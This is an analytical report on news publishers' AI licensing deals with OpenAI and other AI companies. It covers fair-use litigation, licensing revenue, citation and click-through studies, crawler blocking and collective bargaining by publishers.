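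But the same appeals court set a limit in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a case about concert posters reproduced in a book on the Grateful Dead. It held that a copyright owner can't claim lost licensing fees for a transformative use, even though the book's publisher had paid for other images. The licensing deals therefore help the Times only if Stein first finds that OpenAI's use was not transformative, or not transformative enough.

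Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, goes further. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that licences that grant access or avoid litigation "do not establish a broader market". The brief supports neither party, although OpenAI quotes it among the briefs in its favour. An AI company might pay for a fast, clean feed of paywalled articles even if copying them were legal. It might also pay to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win. If OpenAI thought it had a one in five chance of losing a suit that would cost it $100 million, it could sensibly pay $20 million to avoid the suit.

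The point about access is strong, but the point about litigation is weaker than it seems. People buy many ordinary copyright licences to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, yet those are still real markets. The ProMarket article also gives a reason to doubt that fear of lawsuits explains everything, since the same companies keep fighting dozens of cases in which they could lose far more. Sag raises another objection in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025). He argues that deals with large owners such as Axel Springer are feasible, but that no company could license all the text a leading model needs. That may well be true of the whole internet, but the Times only has to show a market for news.

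### What other courts have said

In June 2025, two California judges rejected the argument about licence fees in cases that authors had brought over books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle the authors to it. He ruled that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not. The company later settled for $1.5 billion.

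In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also refused to count lost licence fees as harm, because doing so would be circular. He ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had presented so little evidence of other harm. He thought market dilution could be a winning argument in many cases, and that AI developers would then "generally need to pay copyright holders".

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* has been more encouraging for publishers. Ross had used summaries of legal rulings from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing search tool. In February 2025 a trial judge in Delaware rejected its fair use defence and counted the potential market for AI training data among the markets harmed by Ross's copying. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, ruled on 29 September 2026. A few weeks later, OpenAI told Stein that its own training was "distinguishable" from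 that ruling, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Defendants rarely need to distinguish a decision that helps them, so the appeals court probably ruled at least partly against Ross. The obvious difference is that Ross built a direct rival to the product it copied, while ChatGPT does many things besides reporting news.

None of these rulings binds Stein, who answers to the Second Circuit, the court that decided the Texaco and Grateful Dead cases.

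### Why it matters what the fee is for

A fee for training is direct evidence of the market that the Times says it lost, while a fee for display shows only that companies will pay to summarise current news. Most of the contracts cover both uses, and the companies rarely reveal how they divide the money, so each side can describe the same deal to suit its case. Axel Springer's deal is fairly good evidence for the Times, because the announcement mentioned training and the Financial Times reported a separate payment for the archive. Döpfner's later remark that the deal was not mainly about training is more useful to OpenAI.

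The government made a similar distinction in a footnote. It wrote that whether or not training is fair use, publishers can sell AI companies special access to real-time and paywalled content, and have already done so. Publishers would therefore still have something to sell even if OpenAI won completely on training, though they would have less bargaining power if the court also allowed OpenAI to display their content.

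Licences to display publishers' work may matter most to the claims about what ChatGPT displays. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), another judge in Stein's district ruled against a service that sold excerpts from news stories, partly because the AP already licensed its stories to similar services. But Meltwater copied its excerpts word for word, while ChatGPT mostly paraphrases.

### Suing one company and signing with another

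In May 2025, 17 months after it sued OpenAI, the Times licensed its articles to Amazon for both training and display. The Wall Street Journal reported the price as $20 million to $25 million a year. The paper's chief executive has said its journalism costs close to $2 billion a year, so Amazon's payments cover about 1% of that. The deal is probably more useful as evidence in court, because it shows what a buyer the Times had not sued agreed to pay for its articles, and it covers both of the uses the Times accuses OpenAI of making without payment. The Times has sued three AI companies, according to PPC Land.

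A lawsuit can also end in a licence, as when Folha de S.Paulo, a Brazilian daily, sued OpenAI in 2025 and signed an agreement with it in 2026. USA Today Co., by contrast, was already selling its articles through Microsoft's marketplace when it sued a different AI company in October 2026.

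## Do the deals help publishers or weaken them?

AI licences bring publishers money at almost no extra cost, but rarely more than a few percent of their revenue. A deal may also make a publisher more visible in ChatGPT, although this hardly matters yet because so few people click through from chatbots. It is harder to judge whether signing weakens a publisher, because that depends on what content the publisher can still withhold when the contract ends.

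### How much the money matters

Dotdash Meredith is the best-documented case, because its parent company's accounts revealed what OpenAI was paying. In December 2024 Rasmus Kleis Nielsen wrote for Nieman Lab that the fee was about $16 million a year, or roughly 1% of the publisher's revenue of more than $1.5 billion. OpenAI's payments to Axel Springer were an even smaller share of that company's revenue. Nielsen expected the decline of print to affect both companies far more than OpenAI's payments would.

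The fee is nearly all profit, though, since OpenAI pays for articles the publisher was going to produce anyway. For a publisher with a 10% profit margin, an extra 1% of revenue at no added cost raises profit by a tenth.

By 2026 there were more buyers and the sums had grown. Digiday's *Media Briefing* on the first-quarter results reported that USA Today Co. had called its AI licensing revenue "notable" for the first time. People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith) said its licensing growth came mainly from its deal with Meta. Neither company gave a figure for AI alone because each, like the Times, includes it in a broader line of its accounts. The table compares that line's growth over the year with the change in digital advertising. The dollar changes are calculated from the percentages the companies reported.

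| Publisher | Line that includes AI licensing | First quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Change in digital advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | "Other" digital revenue | $33.75m | +$18.8m | –$2.5m |
| People Inc. | Licensing and other | $40.7m | +$8.4m | –$1.5m (display ads only) |
| The New York Times | Digital affiliate, licensing and other | $45.2m | +$5.1m | +$22.5m |

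If all $8.4 million of the growth at People Inc. came from AI, and OpenAI was still paying $4 million a quarter, the company's AI income was about $12.4 million, or 5% of its digital revenue. The true share must be lower, because People Inc. also credited Apple News+ and syndication for some of the growth. The Times' increase is close to what Amazon's reported fee would add each quarter, but the Times did not attribute it to AI deals.

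The best evidence that the deals help publishers comes from USA Today Co. The increase in its "other" revenue was more than seven times the decline in its digital advertising revenue. Total digital revenue grew 5.2%, but would have fallen without that increase. The company's finance chief, Trisha Gosser, warned investors that AI income would vary and that the first quarter had been particularly strong. In the third quarter, total revenue fell 7.4%, to $519.2 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. That drop of about $41 million was more than twice the earlier increase in "other" revenue.

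People Inc.'s licensing revenue kept growing, reaching $52.7 million in the results it published in November. Rijo (2026) reported in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* that the company's digital advertising had meanwhile fallen 8%.

These payments don't reliably make up for lost readers, as critics say, but that isn't a good reason to refuse them. Barry Diller, who chairs People Inc.'s parent company, said the publisher had lost 65% of its traffic from Google, which increasingly answers questions with its own AI summaries. People Inc. would have lost those visitors whether or not it signed with OpenAI. Google is doing the most damage and isn't paying. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, told investors that many companies were now willing to talk about licensing, "with the notable exception of Google".

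A better reason for caution is that the money may not last. Facebook paid some publishers more than $10 million to appear in its News tab, then stopped in 2022.

### Citations and clicks

OpenAI promised its partners attribution and links as well as money. In August 2026 Press Ranger, which distributes press releases, and OtterlyAI, which sells tools for monitoring AI search, published a study suggesting that partners appear more often in ChatGPT's answers. They matched 129.3 million citations on seven AI platforms against a list of confirmed licensing deals. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations each on ChatGPT, compared with 6.9 for pages from publishers without a deal. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI got 112% more citations per page than unlicensed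 ones.

This doesn't show that deals cause citations, because OpenAI mostly signs prominent publishers, which a chatbot would probably cite often anyway. Across all seven platforms combined, OpenAI's partners had 46% more citations per page, almost the same advantage as on ChatGPT alone. That would make sense if they were better known, although ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of their citations, so the combined figure largely reflects ChatGPT. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no such advantage on those companies' platforms.

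The study also covers only one month, and the two companies did not explain how they chose the unlicensed publishers for comparison. Both companies sell services to clients who want to be visible. A more convincing study would follow publishers before and after they signed and compare them with similar publishers that never signed.

Citations bring in readers only if people click on them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the click-through rate for licensed publishers fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. For publishers without deals, the rate fell from 0.8% in the second quarter to 0.27% in the fourth. The widely repeated figures for licensed publishers come from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access. Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, takes them from a report by the Open Markets Institute, an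 American group that campaigns against monopolies.

Licensed publishers' relative advantage in click-through rates shrank only somewhat, while the rates themselves collapsed for everyone. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) reported that their rate from ChatGPT in the second quarter was almost seven times that of other publishers. In the fourth quarter, licensed publishers' rate was still about five times that of the others. Courtney Radsch, who co-wrote the Open Markets report, therefore goes too far in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) by concluding that the "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated".

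It isn't clear why the rates fell. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) suggested that more partners were sharing the most prominent positions in ChatGPT. But David Buttle, a consultant who helps TollBit develop these reports, wrote that OpenAI's run of deals appeared to have ended early in 2025, which would leave few new partners to share those positions.

Part of the fall may come from the way TollBit calculates the rate, which seems to be visits divided by the number of times a bot fetches a page. TollBit counted one visitor for every 135 fetches in the second quarter of 2025, or 0.74%. If ChatGPT sends a newspaper 100 readers after fetching 2,000 pages, the rate is 5%. If it then fetches 4,000 pages to answer the same questions, the rate halves even though the newspaper still gets 100 readers. ChatGPT did begin to fetch far more from its partners that spring. It fetched their pages 10%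 more often than other publishers' in the first quarter and 88% more often in the second.

Either way, AI apps send publishers few readers. They supplied 0.12% of publishers' referral traffic in late 2025, while Google supplied about 80%, according to TollBit (2026). At that rate, a site with 10 million referred visits a month would get about 12,000 from AI apps. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reported that the share in the first half of 2026 was 0.16% in North America and 0.05% in Europe. Some licensed publishers told Buttle privately that traffic from ChatGPT was growing, and he thought it was reaching "almost meaningful levels" for a few of them.

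A deal also doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will credit the right article. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in CJR the following month, reports that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, although an ordinary Google search would have found every source.

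Results for licensed publishers varied widely. The tools identified excerpts from Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, more accurately than those from most other publishers. But ChatGPT recognised only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, was also an OpenAI partner, and gave no link for that one. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show whether deals help on average. ChatGPT has also improved greatly since early 2025, so its error rate then is weak evidence of its accuracy now.

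### What a publisher can still withhold

In May 2024 Jessica Lessin, founder of The Information, criticised the deals in The Atlantic, a week before that magazine announced its own agreement with OpenAI. She called the deals "settling without litigation" and urged publishers to be patient. According to Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers' AI licensing deals*, she argued that publishers were selling their work for "relative pennies" to companies whose products were "quite clearly intended to replace them".

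Publishers that signed, such as Le Monde, reply that AI companies would have used their articles anyway. Döpfner said a deal would establish the principle that AI companies should pay publishers. Denmark's experience supports Le Monde's point. Nearly all Danish publishers negotiate through one organisation, and none has a deal with OpenAI. The organisation's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI does not dispute having trained on the publishers' articles but will not pay.

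Waiting may have helped News Corp, which signed after Axel Springer for a much higher reported price, but it is also a much larger English-language publisher. The Indian newspaper groups that signed in 2026 reportedly did no better than publishers OpenAI had approached two years earlier.

Lessin was right that chatbots would compete with publishers, but a single publisher could do little to prevent that by refusing to sign. ChatGPT would answer questions about German politics almost as well if it had never seen an article from Welt. Publishers could have made a difference only by refusing together, and only if they could also stop AI companies from copying their work without permission.

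Lessin's argument is stronger on renewal. Francesco Marconi, co-founder of the information company Applied XL, told Digiday in 2024 that after the initial training, an AI company has "little incentive" to renew. Axel Springer could refuse to let OpenAI train later models on its archive, but refusing would matter only if OpenAI had to delete its copies when the licence ended and the courts decided that training requires permission. The companies have not disclosed whether the contract requires deletion.

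New articles give publishers more bargaining power because a chatbot can't report this morning's news from a copy it saved last week. In 2025 TollBit tested how long chatbots reuse a page they have already fetched. It built web pages showing a code that changed every second, then repeatedly asked several chatbots for the latest one. ChatGPT kept giving the same code for about 30 minutes before it fetched the page again, so a publisher that cut off access would affect its answers quite soon. Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was still giving the old code after 16 days. AI companies can change these settings at any time.

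Cutting off access completely is difficult. TollBit found that 42% of the pages ChatGPT-User fetched in late 2025 came from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed it. Publishers can instead enforce a block on their own servers. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reported that People Inc. now stops all but 38 of the tens of thousands of bots that try to copy its sites each day. Vogel told investors that blocking had led to "very productive discussions" with AI companies.

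Even if a publisher completely blocks ChatGPT's crawler, ChatGPT can still find the same facts elsewhere. The Tow Center found it citing a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today had blocked the crawler. Axel Springer can therefore bargain harder over an exclusive in Politico than over Bild's account of a press conference that ten other newspapers covered.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, has taken the opposite approach to Axel Springer's. Its chief executive, Steve Hasker, said it licenses only its text archive, not its live news, according to Playwire's *Reuters' AI Licensing Strategy*, which relays a Press Gazette report. It also signs short-term contracts so that AI companies must soon renegotiate. Thomson Reuters has reported $33 million in AI licensing revenue. But Hasker also found a chatbot giving out almost the full text of breaking Reuters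 stories, so excluding live news from a contract doesn't necessarily stop chatbots from reproducing it.

### Publishers without a deal

Most publishers have no licensing contract. Price lists local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and non-English publishers among those largely absent from the market. For OpenAI, size seems to matter more than language, since it has signed publishers in Germany, France, Spain and Brazil. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest. OpenAI now has several partners in both France and India, but these are also large groups. Village Media, the Canadian local news company, is a rare exception.

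Smaller publishers often can't start talks. Digiday reported in a scorecard of AI companies that many publishers that contact OpenAI get no answer. Pachal wrote in October 2026 that new deals seemed to be slowing even for larger publishers, but OpenAI's two French agreements the following month suggest that it hasn't stopped making deals, at least with publishers of that size.

Buttle objects that the publishers OpenAI pays also get the best positions in ChatGPT. Google's search rankings are opaque too, but he thinks Google generally applied the same rules to everyone, whereas AI executives choose their partners in private. A new publication may therefore struggle to reach enough readers to be worth a deal. He also worries that AI companies will avoid publications that are out of favour with the White House.

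ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that exclusive access to data could also entrench the largest AI companies. Axel Springer's deal raises less concern because it is non-exclusive, but small AI companies may still be unable to afford the fees.

The case for OpenAI is that nobody has to buy from every supplier, and that negotiating a separate contract with each of several thousand small newspapers could cost more than the articles are worth. Marketplaces with standard terms would reduce that cost. TollBit, one such marketplace, says more than 7,000 sites have installed its system, but AI companies still have to agree to pay. Nielsen advised smaller publishers to stop waiting for a deal and concentrate on their readers.

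Journalists don't automatically benefit when their employer signs a licensing deal. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, they should receive an appropriate share of what online services pay publishers for using press articles. But the directive predates ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether this covers training fees. In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in their staff's articles, so journalists get a share only if they or their union negotiate one. Any payments would be modest. If Axel Springer received €12 million a year and passed a quarter of it to 3,000 journalists, each would get €1,000 a year.

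### Negotiating together

Publishers have tried to improve their position by working together. The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which Buttle co-founded, began in February 2026 with the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News. Tobitt reported that the New York Times and more than 40 others joined that October. Its members now include publishers that have signed with OpenAI and publishers that are suing it.

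SPUR writes common technical standards but does not negotiate licences, so its members still make their own deals. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first standard gives AI companies a way to record each time they retrieve, use, cite or display an article, and to send the records to the publisher. If AI companies adopted it, publishers would have better information for negotiating usage-based fees, though they would still need a way to check the records.

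The RSL Collective, a nonprofit launched in September 2025, plans to offer AI companies a single licence for the work of all its members. When the Reuters Institute wrote about it in 2026, it had about 1,500 members, including the Guardian, the AP and People Inc., but the licence was not yet active. A small newspaper could join without needing a meeting with OpenAI. However, the collective will have much less power if its largest members keep selling the same articles separately.

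Danish publishers have tried negotiating as a single group. Their organisation includes the public broadcaster as well as private companies, so OpenAI can't sign with the largest publisher and ignore the rest. The organisation has won interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets they show. OpenAI has still not agreed to pay, and in February 2026 the organisation announced that it was suing OpenAI. A united group can refuse to sell, but this may put little pressure on OpenAI if the group represents a small market and OpenAI has already trained on its members' articles.

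Radsch therefore wants laws that support collective licensing. The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* cites Canada and Australia as places where collective bargaining has worked. Canada is a doubtful example, because Meta responded to the country's law in 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Australia's government has since proposed a 2.25% tax on major technology platforms that don't make deals with news publishers, which would make it more expensive to refuse them.
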